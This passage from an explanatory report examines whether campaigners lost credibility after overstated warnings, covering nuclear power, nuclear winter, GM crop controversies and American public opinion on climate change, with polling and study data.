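Monbiot's other worry was climate change. He cited the environmental writer Mark Lynas, who had warned that cancelling nuclear programmes could raise warming from two degrees towards three. The same concern led the Finnish Greens, who had left the government in 2002 and again in 2014 over new reactors, to vote in favour of nuclear power at their 2022 party conference. Members argued for the change mainly as a way to replace fossil fuels, and exaggerated death tolls had little to do with it, as far as the public argument shows.

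### Public support and the return of reactors

Polls show no clear penalty for the campaigners. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in early March 2011, just before Fukushima, and 57% again a year later. Support fell to 44% in 2016, which Gallup suggested was because cheap petrol had made people worry less about energy, and recovered to 61% by 2025. If the overstatements exposed in 2011 had discredited the movement, support should have risen in the following years, though few Americans are likely to have followed an argument in a British newspaper.

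Campaigners won their biggest political victories after real accidents. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and again in June 2011, three months after Fukushima. The German government had extended the lives of its reactors only months before Fukushima, and it reversed that decision within days of the accident. Voters had seen the accidents on television, and probably few of them relied on a particular estimate of cancer deaths.

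Cost caused much of the remaining damage to the nuclear industry. American utilities placed their last reactor order for decades in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1974. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly, and borrowing had become expensive. Reactors also went far over budget in countries whose governments wanted them. Finland's Olkiluoto 3 entered regular service in 2023, fourteen years late. The cost of France's Flamanville reactor rose from €3.3 billion to about €13 billion. Supporters of nuclear power argue that public fear, which campaigners encouraged, made regulators demand expensive safety features. This is probably true in part, but it would show that the campaigners had influence, not that they had lost it.

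Several governments have recently changed course on nuclear power. Belgium's parliament voted in May 2025 to repeal the country's phase-out law, and a month later the World Bank dropped its long refusal to finance nuclear power. In January 2026 Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called his country's nuclear exit a serious strategic mistake, although his government has not reopened any reactors. That month the company that ran Fukushima restarted a reactor in Japan, its first since the disaster. Taiwan, however, closed its last reactor in May 2025. Most voters in a referendum that August wanted to restart it, but turnout was too low for the result to count.

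The timing suggests that energy needs drove these reversals. The dispute over Chernobyl's death toll was public by 2006, and Monbiot's columns appeared in 2011, yet most European governments reconsidered only after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and gas prices soared. Belgium, whose government included Green ministers, decided within a month to keep two reactors running. Merz complained that Germany lacked generating capacity. Years of criticism may have made campaigners easier to ignore when the crisis came, but nobody has measured this.

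### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter began as a warning about weapons, and it shows more clearly how one failed forecast can do lasting damage to an idea's credibility. In the early 1980s the astronomer and television presenter Carl Sagan, the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco and several colleagues calculated the effects of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Burning cities would send up huge amounts of black smoke, which sunlight would heat and lift further. If the smoke rose eight to ten miles, it would reach the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, and spread around the planet for months. The scientists estimated that the middle of the continents could cool by as much as 70 degrees Fahrenheit.

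Sagan took the warning to the popular media in October 1983, two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* quotes the scientists' statement that the extinction of humanity "cannot be excluded". This wording properly presents extinction as a worst case, but critics were less careful. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) says Sagan posited "the extinction of Homo sapiens" and omits the qualification. It also quotes George Rathjens of MIT, who thought nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public".

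The first calculations of nuclear winter used a one-dimensional model, which treats the atmosphere as a single column of air. Governments and international bodies paid for larger studies, which softened the most extreme predictions of cold but still pointed to a catastrophe, according to Ross (2025) in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. Stephen Schneider was among the climate scientists who publicly argued that the original forecast was too severe. The warning still had some influence on policy. Mikhail Gorbachev later recalled that models of nuclear winter had encouraged him to seek disarmament, though politicians' memories of their own motives are weak evidence.

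Sagan made a damaging mistake during the Gulf War. On 22 January 1991, as the first Kuwaiti oil wells burned, he told *Nightline* that the effects would be "very similar" to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which caused a "year without a summer". He said crop failure and starvation seemed to be "in the cards" for South Asia and perhaps for much of the Northern Hemisphere. Zimmer (1992), who reported the forecast in *Discover*, found that other scientists had expected much smaller effects. British and German teams predicted local cooling and a normal monsoon. Even Turco, using scaled-down figures for the smoke, expected only a cooling of up to five degrees in the Middle East and a layer of smoke over the hemisphere too thin to see.

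The British and German forecasts were nearly right. Kuwait was at times 20 degrees colder than normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record, but the monsoon arrived and global temperatures did not change. The smoke never rose above about four miles. It was only half as dark as scientists had assumed, so it absorbed less sunlight, and it mixed with water, which probably helped the rain remove it.

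Turco blamed television, where "all the contingencies get dropped out" and a scientist is left with one prediction. But Sagan had about two minutes and could have mentioned that other forecasts were much milder, so the format only partly explains the overstatement.

The oil fires produced less than 1% of the smoke that a full nuclear war would, and Turco considered the comparison irrelevant. But Sagan had invited it in a *Los Angeles Times* editorial. Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) describes how the editorial suggested that the smoke could demonstrate the theory of nuclear winter. The newspaper pointed out that the smoke's failure to do so did not prove the theory wrong. The fires did, however, expose mistaken assumptions about smoke that nuclear winter models also used.

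Opponents have continued to cite the episode. Fred Singer, the physicist who had debated Sagan on *Nightline*, dismissed nuclear winter as "politics disguised as science" in an article for the Independent Institute. *Saddam Hussein's Climate Experiment* (2018), an article on the conservative website American Thinker, retold the forecast as the failed test of a climate model. Zimmer had written in 1992 that many people might now wonder whether to believe warnings about global warming, but no poll shows whether they did.

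Official interest in nuclear winter and money for studying it also declined, according to *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a summary of a 2024 report from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Kuwait may have contributed, but the Soviet Union broke up at the end of the same year, and Ross attributes the long neglect to the end of the Cold War. Sagan and Turco (1993) repeated the warning for the smaller remaining arsenals in *Nuclear winter in the post-Cold War era*, but by then people were much less afraid of nuclear war.

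Atmospheric scientists returned to the subject in 2007 and included smaller wars, such as one between India and Pakistan. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system*, a review of this work, describes cooling that begins within weeks and peaks two to three years after the war. Scientists at American weapons laboratories dispute how severe the cooling would be. Ross points out that these laboratories benefit from spending on nuclear weapons, and that the university scientists have political aims.

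The US Congress asked the National Academies for an independent review, and their committee published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025. The committee described four possible wars, from a single explosion to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, and criticised many older studies for assuming tens of thousands. It found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about how modern cities would burn, and concluded that nobody can yet give precise consequences for any particular war. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, one of its messages was that researchers should concentrate less on extreme cases.

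Edward Teller, the weapons physicist who called Sagan a "propagandizer", argued in the 1980s that the uncertainties were too great for firm conclusions, and the committee's findings partly support him. But uncertainty doesn't mean the danger is small. Ross reports that existing studies largely agree that the world would cool substantially if enough smoke reached the upper atmosphere, but disagree about whether it would get there. A United Nations scientific panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

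## Did campaigners against genetically modified crops lose their influence when their claims failed?

Campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops lost the respect of many scientists and at least one prominent ally when four of their best-known claims about harm turned out to be wrong or unsupported, but they kept most of their influence on policy. The European Union still grows almost no GM crops, partly because governments and shoppers had other reasons for rejecting them.

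Scientists make a genetically modified (GM) crop by inserting a gene, often from an unrelated species, into its DNA. Most GM crops sold today have one or both of two traits. Bt crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* that makes them produce a protein that kills certain insects. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, which the American company Monsanto sold as Roundup, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. In *Lessons learned from the introduction of genetically engineered crops*, Quemada (2022) reports that farmers in 26 countries planted 192 million hectares of GM crops in 2018. He lists seven scientific bodies that have found GM food safe, including the World Health Organization and Britain's Royal Society. They limit that judgement to approved crops, because regulators assess each crop separately and a badly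 chosen gene could make a plant harmful.

### Pusztai's potatoes

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biologist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, went on the British television programme *World in Action* to describe unpublished work. He was an expert on lectins, plant proteins that often poison insects, and had fed rats potatoes carrying the gene for a snowdrop lectin. He said the potatoes had stunted the rats' growth and damaged their immune systems. *Mendel in the Kitchen* (2004) quotes him as saying it was "very, very unfair to use our fellow citizens as guinea pigs". According to *Advocacy Science*, a set of case studies from biotechnology, the institute's director at first congratulated him on his modest presentation. The director then suspended him, seized his data and did not renew his contract.

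The Royal Society sent the data to six anonymous reviewers. Its *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) explains that the GM potatoes contained almost 20% less protein than the ordinary ones, so the rats that ate them for 110 days also received extra protein. Either difference could have affected their organs. The people taking the measurements apparently knew which rats had eaten what, and Pusztai's team had used the wrong statistical tests. The society advised against drawing any conclusion from the work. The Committee on Toxicity, a government advisory body, had been almost as critical a month earlier in its *Statement on studies of potatoes genetically modified to produce Galanthus nivalis lectin*, where it also noted that nobody had planned to sell these potatoes.

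In October 1999 Ewen and Pusztai (1999) published *Effect of diets containing genetically modified potatoes expressing Galanthus nivalis lectin* in *The Lancet*. They had fed groups of six rats for ten days and reported changes in the lining of the stomach and gut. They did not repeat the claims about growth and immunity that had made the headlines. The journal's editor denied that publication vindicated Pusztai, according to a news report reposted by IATP, an American farm policy group. Sir Aaron Klug, president of the Royal Society, said the society "would not have published this paper", according to edie's *Royal Society criticises Lancet publication of GM research*.

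Pusztai became a martyr for the campaign after he lost his job. Friends of the Earth found 22 scientists to support him in February 1999. One of the *Lancet* reviewers thought his paper was flawed but wanted it published to avoid suspicions of a conspiracy. British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products. In June 1999, the month of the Royal Society's review, several European governments announced that they would block new approvals, beginning a moratorium that lasted until 2004.

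British shoppers already had a strong reason to doubt official advice on food when GM soya arrived from America in 1996. For years ministers had told them that beef was safe despite an epidemic of "mad cow disease", and in March of that year the government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating it.

### Monarch butterflies and maize pollen

In May 1999 three scientists at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that pollen from Bt maize could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. The caterpillars eat only milkweed, which often grows in and around maize fields. The scientists put 25 caterpillars on leaves dusted with Bt pollen, 25 on leaves dusted with ordinary maize pollen and 25 on clean leaves. After four days, 11 of the caterpillars on Bt pollen had died, and none of the others had.

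The experiment was small but sound, and the scientists called for more data. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Butterfly Experiment Highlights Biotech Hazards* (2000), an article by opponents of the technology, reported the deaths accurately. It quoted the scientists on the "potentially profound implications" for monarchs and acknowledged that the scientists had since emphasised the differences between the laboratory and the field.

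To judge the danger to wild monarchs, researchers had to estimate how many caterpillars would meet a harmful dose of Bt maize pollen. Suppose half of the caterpillars live near maize, 19% of the maize is Bt, and a quarter of the caterpillars are feeding while the pollen falls. Then about 2.4% (0.5 × 0.19 × 0.25) are exposed, and most of those will eat too little pollen to be harmed. The 19% comes from *Impact of Bt corn pollen on monarch butterfly populations* (Sears, Hellmich and colleagues, 2001), and the other two figures are invented to show the method. After two years of work in several American states and Canada, Sears and colleagues concluded that the effect of the Bt varieties then on sale was negligible. One early variety had much more toxic pollen, and its makers let its licence lapse.

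The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) still recommends a gap of 20 metres between the only GM maize grown in Europe and protected habitats with sensitive butterflies and moths. But EFSA's *Assessment of the 2023 post‐market environmental monitoring report* describes the risk as hypothetical, because nobody has identified a species sensitive enough to be in danger.

### Séralini's rats

On 19 September 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a molecular biologist at the University of Caen, announced that GM maize and Roundup had harmed rats in a two-year experiment, emphasising the tumours. His paper included photographs of treated rats with very large tumours but no photographs of untreated rats. Reporters who wanted to see the paper early had to promise not to consult other scientists, so many of the first stories contained no criticism.

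Séralini's team had divided 200 rats into groups of ten, with ten groups of each sex. For each sex, the team compared nine groups with a control group that ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. Séralini, Clair and colleagues (2014) gave the number of females with mammary tumours in the republished version, *Long-term toxicity of a Roundup herbicide and a Roundup-tolerant genetically modified maize*.

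| Diet | Lowest dose | Middle dose | Highest dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM maize | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| GM maize sprayed with Roundup | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ordinary maize, with Roundup in the water | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Ordinary maize and plain water (controls) | 5 of 10 | | |

Every treated group did worse than the controls. But the team used Sprague-Dawley rats, which often develop tumours in old age whatever they eat. In one study, more than 70% of the females did. If each female has a 70% chance of a tumour, a group of ten will contain five or fewer affected rats about one time in seven. Because all nine treated groups shared one control group, a control group with few tumours by chance would make all nine look worse. The groups fed the lowest and highest doses of unsprayed GM maize differed by one rat.

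Séralini and colleagues replied that they had designed a general toxicity study, not a cancer study, which would normally need 50 rats in each group. They also pointed out that Monsanto had taken measurements from the same number of rats per group in the 90-day trial that European regulators accepted. The comparison is a fair criticism of the regulators, but it doesn't support the claim about cancer, which Séralini had chosen to present as the main finding.

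The journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology* retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud but considered the results inconclusive. Another journal republished it in June 2014, after reviewers had checked only that the scientific content was unchanged. Court documents released in 2017 showed that the first journal's editor had once been under contract to Monsanto. He said the contract was not in force when he retracted the paper and had not influenced him.

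The European Commission funded a larger test. Steinberg, van der Voet and colleagues (2019), in *Lack of adverse effects in subchronic and chronic toxicity/carcinogenicity studies*, fed the same type of maize to rats of a breed that develops fewer tumours, in groups at least four times as large. They found no adverse effects from the maize after two years, whether or not it had been sprayed. They did not repeat the test of Roundup in drinking water.

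Kenya banned GM crops in November 2012 because of Séralini's announcement and lifted the ban only in 2022, almost nine years after the retraction.

### Farmer suicides in India

Some campaigners blamed Bt cotton for a wave of suicides among Indian farmers. They argued that farmers borrowed money for expensive seed, lost the crop and killed themselves when they could not repay the loan. The Indian activist Vandana Shiva called the crops "seeds of suicide", and in October 2008 Prince Charles linked the suicides to failed GM varieties. The *Daily Mail* ran a story that November headlined "The GM genocide".

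India approved Bt cotton in 2002. Police records show 17,971 farmer suicides that year, when hardly any farmers grew it, and 16,196 in 2008, when it covered about four-fifths of the country's cotton fields. If the seed had been driving large numbers of farmers to suicide, the total should have risen steeply. The records are imperfect, but they could hide such a rise only if they missed thousands of deaths, and more each year.

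In October 2008, a few weeks before the *Daily Mail*'s story, researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute published a review. They found no sign of a surge in suicides and concluded that Bt cotton was neither a necessary nor a sufficient cause of them. They thought it might have added to farmers' debts in some districts in the first years, when sellers offered unsuitable varieties and counterfeit seed during a drought. Jonas Kathage and Matin Qaim (2012), who followed cotton-growing households from 2002 to 2008, estimated that Bt cotton had raised yields by 24% per acre and profits by 50%.

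Some academics still defend the claim. In 2015 the ecologist Andrew Paul Gutierrez and colleagues reported that suicides rose with the use of Bt cotton in rain-fed areas. Their figures are for whole regions, so they can't show whether the farmers who died were growing Bt cotton. Debt and crop failure do contribute to suicides in rural India, and campaigners were right to draw attention to them, but they were wrong to single out one seed as the cause.

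### Objections that fared better

GM crops did harm monarch butterflies, but through the loss of milkweed rather than through pollen. In the 1990s most of the milkweed in the upper Midwest grew among maize and soya, where it survived ordinary weed control but not glyphosate. Herbicide-tolerant varieties rose from 7% of American soya and no maize in 1996 to more than 90% of both by 2014, and milkweed disappeared from the fields. Pleasants and Oberhauser (2012), in *Milkweed loss in agricultural fields because of herbicide use*, estimated that between 1999 and 2010 the Midwest lost 58% of its milkweed and its production of monarchs fell by 81%.

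Karen Oberhauser was one of the scientists who dismissed the danger from pollen in 2001, so she cannot be accused of simply opposing the technology. Oberhauser (2026), in *Eastern North American Monarch Butterfly Conservation Needs and Opportunities*, describes widespread scientific support for the view that this loss of habitat was the main cause of the monarchs' decline. An earlier statistical analysis, *Monarch butterfly population decline in North America*, also linked the decline mainly to glyphosate. Some researchers think that deaths during migration matter more. *Insecticides, more than herbicides, land use, and climate, are associated with declines*, a study of Midwestern butterflies in general, attributes their declines mainly to insecticides.

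Campaigners did take up the stronger argument, about the loss of milkweed. The Center for Food Safety's *Monarch Decline and Genetically Engineered Crops* cites an estimate that Iowa's fields lost 98.7% of their milkweed between 1999 and 2012. By then, though, the public had been hearing about poisonous pollen for more than a decade, and advocates of GM crops could answer any mention of monarchs by citing the 2001 research.

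Critics were also right to predict that weeds would adapt. When farmers spray a field with the same chemical every year, the few weeds that survive produce the next generation, and resistant plants take over. A 2016 report by the US National Academies found no extra health risks from GM foods but described resistant weeds as a major agricultural problem. Farmers have responded with additional herbicides and crops that tolerate them. Quemada accepts that the amount of herbicide has grown but argues that the shift to glyphosate made it less toxic overall.

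The complaint about corporate control is partly a matter of values, so no experiment can refute it. Farmers who buy patented seed usually agree not to replant seed from their harvest, and in 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Monsanto against an Indiana farmer, Vernon Bowman, who had grown new crops from patented soya. After a series of mergers, four companies sell around half of the world's commercial seed. Patents and mergers affect conventional seed too, so a ban on GM crops would not remove the problem.

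### Lynas and the Nobel laureates

The campaign's best-known defector was Mark Lynas, the environmental writer whose climate warnings had influenced Monbiot's views on nuclear power. Lynas had helped destroy GM crop trials in Britain in the 1990s, and on 3 January 2013 he apologised for this at the Oxford Farming Conference. He said that writing about climate change had taught him to rely on peer-reviewed science, and that he then found he could not defend his opinions on GM crops in the same way. Unlike the Finnish Greens on nuclear power, he changed his position because the claims themselves were weak. Some former colleagues said he had exaggerated his role in the movement. The movement did not split, and no European government changed its policy because of him.

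In June 2016, more than 100 Nobel laureates asked Greenpeace to stop opposing GM crops, particularly Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene. The body turns beta-carotene into vitamin A, and a shortage of this vitamin blinds and kills many young children in poor countries. The laureates asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered the opposition a "crime against humanity".

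Greenpeace denied that it was blocking the rice. The laureates had a reasonable complaint, since activists had torn up a trial field in the Philippines in 2013 and Greenpeace had fought the crop for years. But the rice was not ready in 2016. The International Rice Research Institute, which was developing it, had found that it yielded less than local varieties, and no regulator had yet received a final version to approve for farmers. The laureates blamed Greenpeace alone for a delay that had several causes. Greenpeace kept its position, and the letter had no visible effect on any government's decisions.

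### What the campaigns kept

European restrictions on GM crops stayed in place even after campaigners' claims were corrected. By Quemada's count, the EU has authorised only eleven GM plants for cultivation, seven of them carnations. Farmers currently grow only one, the insect-resistant maize MON 810, in Spain and Portugal. Since 2015, member states have been able to ban the cultivation of EU-approved GM crops on their own territory, and more than half did so almost at once. The EU still imports large amounts of GM soya and maize for animal feed, so Europeans avoid growing and seeing GM crops more than they avoid using them.

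Campaigners also won labelling laws. The EU requires a label on food if more than 0.9% of an ingredient comes from an approved GM crop. American campaigners lost a referendum on labelling in California in November 2012, weeks after many of them had cited Séralini's study. But Vermont passed a labelling law in 2014, and Congress adopted a national one in 2016 to prevent differing state rules. The national law became compulsory in 2022. Many campaigners found it weak because companies can put the information behind a scannable code.

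In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial growing. Greenpeace and a network of Filipino farmers and scientists went to court, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, along with one for a Bt aubergine. The judges cited conflicting scientific opinions and a lack of full certainty about safety, and ordered the government to stop until it could prove that the crops were safe. Under this kind of precautionary reasoning, campaigners can win by showing that some scientists still disagree, without convincing most of them.

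Public doubt has also outlasted the corrections. A Pew Research Center survey of 20 countries and territories in 2019 and 2020 found that a median of 48% of people considered GM foods unsafe to eat, while 13% considered them safe. A Pew survey published in 2015 found that 88% of American scientists thought GM foods were safe, compared with 37% of the public. Worry may be fading in Europe. About two-thirds of EU citizens told pollsters in 2010 that they worried about GM food, and 27% picked it from a list of concerns in 2019. The questions were different, which may explain some of the fall.

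### Gene-edited crops in 2026

Gene editing lets scientists change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without leaving a gene from another species. The European Court of Justice ruled in July 2018 that edited plants came under the existing law on GM organisms, which made them almost impossible to sell in the EU.

In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to loosen the rules for gene-edited plants. The EU will treat edited plants much like conventional ones if the changes are limited and could have arisen naturally or through ordinary breeding. Sellers will have to label the seeds of these plants, but not the food. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GM rules. The new rules apply only two years after the law enters into force, so the old ones still governed edited crops throughout 2026.

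England changed its rules sooner. Parliament passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act in March 2023, and since November 2025 companies have been able to seek approval for edited plants under a simpler procedure, with no special label on the food. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland kept the older rules. In May 2025 Britain and the EU agreed to negotiate a food trade deal under which Britain would follow many European rules, so English plant breeders asked for an exemption.

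### Overstatement by the other side

Supporters of GM crops also made inflated claims, and few of them visibly lost credibility. In July 2000 *Time* put Golden Rice on its cover with the words "This rice could save a million kids a year". That first version contained so little beta-carotene that a child could not have eaten enough of it to get the vitamin A they needed. The developers later raised the level about twentyfold, but no country approved the rice for farmers until 2021. In 2015 a nutrition journal retracted a study that had shown the benefits of Golden Rice for Chinese children. Nobody had shown its measurements to be wrong, but the researchers could not prove that they had properly informed all the parents.

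The most serious case concerned the weedkiller Roundup. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to people. Internal emails released in 2017 during lawsuits against Monsanto suggested that its employees had written much of the text. The journal did not retract the review until late 2025, 25 years after publishing it, whereas Séralini's paper was retracted after 14 months. The journal's co-editor-in-chief, Martin van den Berg, objected to the hidden authorship and to the review's reliance on Monsanto's unpublished studies. Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who study the history of science, found that researchers had kept citing the review heavily after the emails came out.

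The emails hurt Monsanto in court, where lawyers for people with cancer used them to attack the company's honesty. In 2020 Bayer, which had bought Monsanto two years earlier, agreed to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle most of the claims. The company's influence on policy suffered much less. The EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years in November 2023, six years after the emails became public. Regulators had many other studies to consider, and a ghostwritten review does not prove that glyphosate causes cancer. But anti-GM campaigners were right in this case that the industry had manipulated research, as they had long alleged.

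### Why influence outlasted credibility

Campaigners kept their influence on policy in this case even though they lost scientific credibility. One reason is that governments acted within months, while the corrections took years. Restrictions are also harder to undo than to keep. A new GM crop needs approval from a large majority of EU governments or, if they disagree, a decision by the Commission, so a doubtful minority can delay it without having to prove anything.

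The restrictions also had support for other reasons. Quemada, who favours the technology, thinks a major source of European opposition is a dislike of "industrial" farming, which rat experiments could not change. He also mentions distrust of regulators, the role of large companies and the lack of any obvious benefit to consumers. Insect-resistant maize saves farmers money, but shoppers who refuse it lose almost nothing. By contrast, Europeans who rejected nuclear power could face higher electricity bills when gas ran short, and many governments then changed their minds.

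He includes the alarming studies among the causes of Europe's rejection of GM food, and he may be right, especially for 1998 and 1999, when many people first heard of it. Nobody has measured how much Pusztai's broadcast added to the distrust that mad cow disease had already produced. If it added little, the campaigners risked their scientific reputation for claims they did not need.

The campaigners' better arguments are now part of the law. Under the agreement of December 2025, plants edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify for the looser European rules. The evidence on resistant weeds and lost milkweed is a sound reason to exclude herbicide-tolerant plants, and it does not depend on Séralini's rat study.

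## Did alarming climate messages lose the public?

Alarming climate messages did not lose the American public as a whole, but Republicans have become far more likely to think the news exaggerates global warming. The share of all Americans who think so was 31% in 1997 and 32% in March 2026. A 2009 scandal over climate scientists' emails reduced trust mainly among conservatives, while a recession and party politics were also pushing concern down. Many critics say climate science has lost its credibility because forecasts of disaster failed, but they infer this from the failures and have not measured it.

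### One question since 1997

Gallup first asked Americans in 1997 whether the news generally exaggerates the seriousness of global warming, gets it right or underestimates it, and now asks every March. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* reports that in 2026, 32% said "exaggerated", the lowest share since 2006, and a record 44% said "underestimated". A year earlier, 41% had said "exaggerated". Gallup interviewed 1,000 adults by telephone, according to NCSE's *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (2026), and with samples of that size a nine-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

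The national figure hides a large split between the parties.

| Year | All adults who say "exaggerated" | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 31% | 34% | 23% |
| 2008 | 35% | 59% | 18% |
| 2009 | 41% | 66% | about 20% |
| 2014 | over 40% | 68% | 18% |
| 2026 | 32% | 71% | 3% |

Independents have less of a party line to follow, so a general loss of trust should be easier to see among them. The share of independents who said "exaggerated" rose from 33% in 2008 to 44% in 2009. It was 38% in 2025, according to Gallup's *Record-High 48% Call Global Warming a Serious Threat*, and fell to 30% in 2026.

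Myron Ebell, who led climate policy at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank opposed to most regulation, said in 2014 that "alarmists" had "turned off the public by hyping their claims". The institute's *Public interest in climate change declining, but unaffected by recent scandals* also quotes him as saying that people had seen through the hype over time. The "exaggerated" share fell by about ten points over the next twelve years, but it should have kept rising if he had been right about the public as a whole.

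His view fits Republicans much better, but the sociologist Riley Dunlap, in *Climate-Change Views*, argued that they changed their minds because Republican politicians turned sceptical and their voters followed. In 1997 Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to think that global warming had already begun. That year governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol to cut emissions, and conservative commentators such as Rush Limbaugh attacked both the evidence and the proposed cuts. Over the next decade, the share of Republicans who said that most scientists believe in global warming rose from 39% to 56%. Many apparently accepted that scientists agreed but still thought the news exaggerated the problem.

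Gallup's question is a limited measure of credibility. It is about the news, so an answer of "exaggerated" could be a complaint about journalists, campaigners or scientists. The share who think the coverage is about right fell from 34% in 1997 to 21% in 2026, which Gallup suspects reflects a general loss of trust in the media. Answers also depend on who is in power. Gallup thinks the 2026 shift may be a reaction to President Trump's reversal of earlier climate policies, which has little to do with how accurate the warnings were. These polls also can't show what Americans would have said if the warnings had been more careful.

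### The emails and the glaciers

In November 2009 an unknown person copied more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia, in Britain, and put them online. In one email the unit's director, Phil Jones, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline". He meant a decline in values from certain tree rings, which scientists use to estimate temperatures from before thermometers, but critics took him to mean a fall in global temperature. The tree-ring values had stopped following the measured warming after about 1960. For a graph on the cover of a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report, Jones had replaced the recent tree-ring values with thermometer readings, and the graph did not show where he had done so.

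Sir Muir Russell, who led a British inquiry, concluded in 2010 that the graph was misleading and that the unit had not been open enough with its data, but he did not doubt the scientists' honesty. The emails had revealed that the graph was simplified, but they contained no evidence that the scientists had invented the warming.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, overstated the threat to Himalayan glaciers in its 2007 report, which said they would very likely disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The IPCC took the date from an environmental group's report, which had taken it from a magazine interview. Glaciologists pointed out that ice hundreds of metres thick could not melt so fast, and the IPCC withdrew the claim in January 2010.

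The best survey of the emails' effect comes from Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues (2013), in *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust*. They questioned 2,164 Americans in the autumn of 2008 and another 1,001 around New Year 2010, some weeks after the emails appeared and before the IPCC admitted its mistake. Between the two surveys, the share who trusted scientists as a source of information about global warming fell nine points to 74%, and the share who thought the world was warming fell from 71% to 57%.

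Only 29% of the second group had heard of the emails, and about a quarter had followed the story at all. Of those who followed it, 53% said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists. That is about one American in eight, which could account for the whole nine-point drop only if at least two-thirds of them had trusted scientists beforehand, and many probably had not. Among people who followed the story, 80% of conservatives and 9% of liberals reported losing trust. Leiserowitz and colleagues compared the scandal to a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already have in mind.

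They also cite two polls from late 2009, taken two weeks apart with the same question. Trust in what scientists say about the environment dropped by 11% between the two. A recession wouldn't lower trust that quickly, so this is some of the better evidence for a real effect. But different organisations ran the two polls, and pollsters often get slightly different answers to the same question.

The emails may also have hurt trust indirectly, because they weakened belief in global warming among American television weather forecasters, whom 56% of the public trusted for information on the subject.

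Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that Anderegg and Goldsmith found internet searches for "climategate" fell by half every six days. Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* points out that people who search for a scandal may want proof of wrongdoing or simply some context, so the figures measure interest, not opinion.

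Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports a June 2010 survey in which a third of Americans remembered hearing about the emails, and 71% of those could not recall anything specific. A quarter remembered hearing of mistakes in the IPCC report. Only 9% of Americans said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, and 13% said the same of IPCC reports. The glacier claim was the more serious inaccuracy, but fewer people had noticed it.

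The evidence on lasting damage is mixed. In Stanford's polls, the share of Americans who placed at least moderate trust in scientists on environmental questions was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020. But when Leiserowitz and colleagues repeated their question in May 2011, trust had regained only two of the nine points it had lost. Trust in Stanford's polls could also have dipped for several years between 2006 and 2020.

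### The recession and the parties

Concern about global warming had begun to fall before anyone saw the emails. The share of Americans who called it exaggerated reached a then-record 41% in March 2009, six points above the previous year and eight months before the emails were released, according to Gallup's *Increased Number Think Global Warming Is "Exaggerated"* (2009). It rose seven more points to 48% by March 2010, still the highest figure Gallup has recorded. Gallup's *Americans' Global Warming Concerns Continue to Drop* (2010) listed the scandal as a possible cause, along with a snowy winter and conservative criticism. A year later the share was back at 43%, according to UPI's *Americans' concern over warming slips* (2011). The emails can therefore explain at most about half of the two-year rise, and most of the increase after their release was gone within a year.

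The recession was the obvious alternative explanation. American unemployment rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to about 10% at the end of 2009, and people who fear for their jobs worry less about the climate. *Declining public concern about climate change* (Scruggs and Benegal, 2012) found that concern fell as much in Europe as in the United States between April 2008 and September 2009. Europe had the same financial crisis but different parties and commentators, and the emails were not yet public. In Britain, the share of people who thought the climate was changing fell from 91% in 2005 to 78% in 2010, according to *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism*. The psychologist Nicholas Pidgeon, who ran the British surveys, blamed the financial crisis, fatigue with the issue and the growing prominence of sceptics in politics.

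Benegal (2018), in *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions*, found that exposure to economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny climate change. Gallup's *Conservatives' Doubts About Global Warming Grow* reports that liberals as well as conservatives were more inclined to say "exaggerated" in 2010 than in 2008. Economic risk would help to explain why liberals shifted too, since few of them would have been taking cues from Limbaugh.

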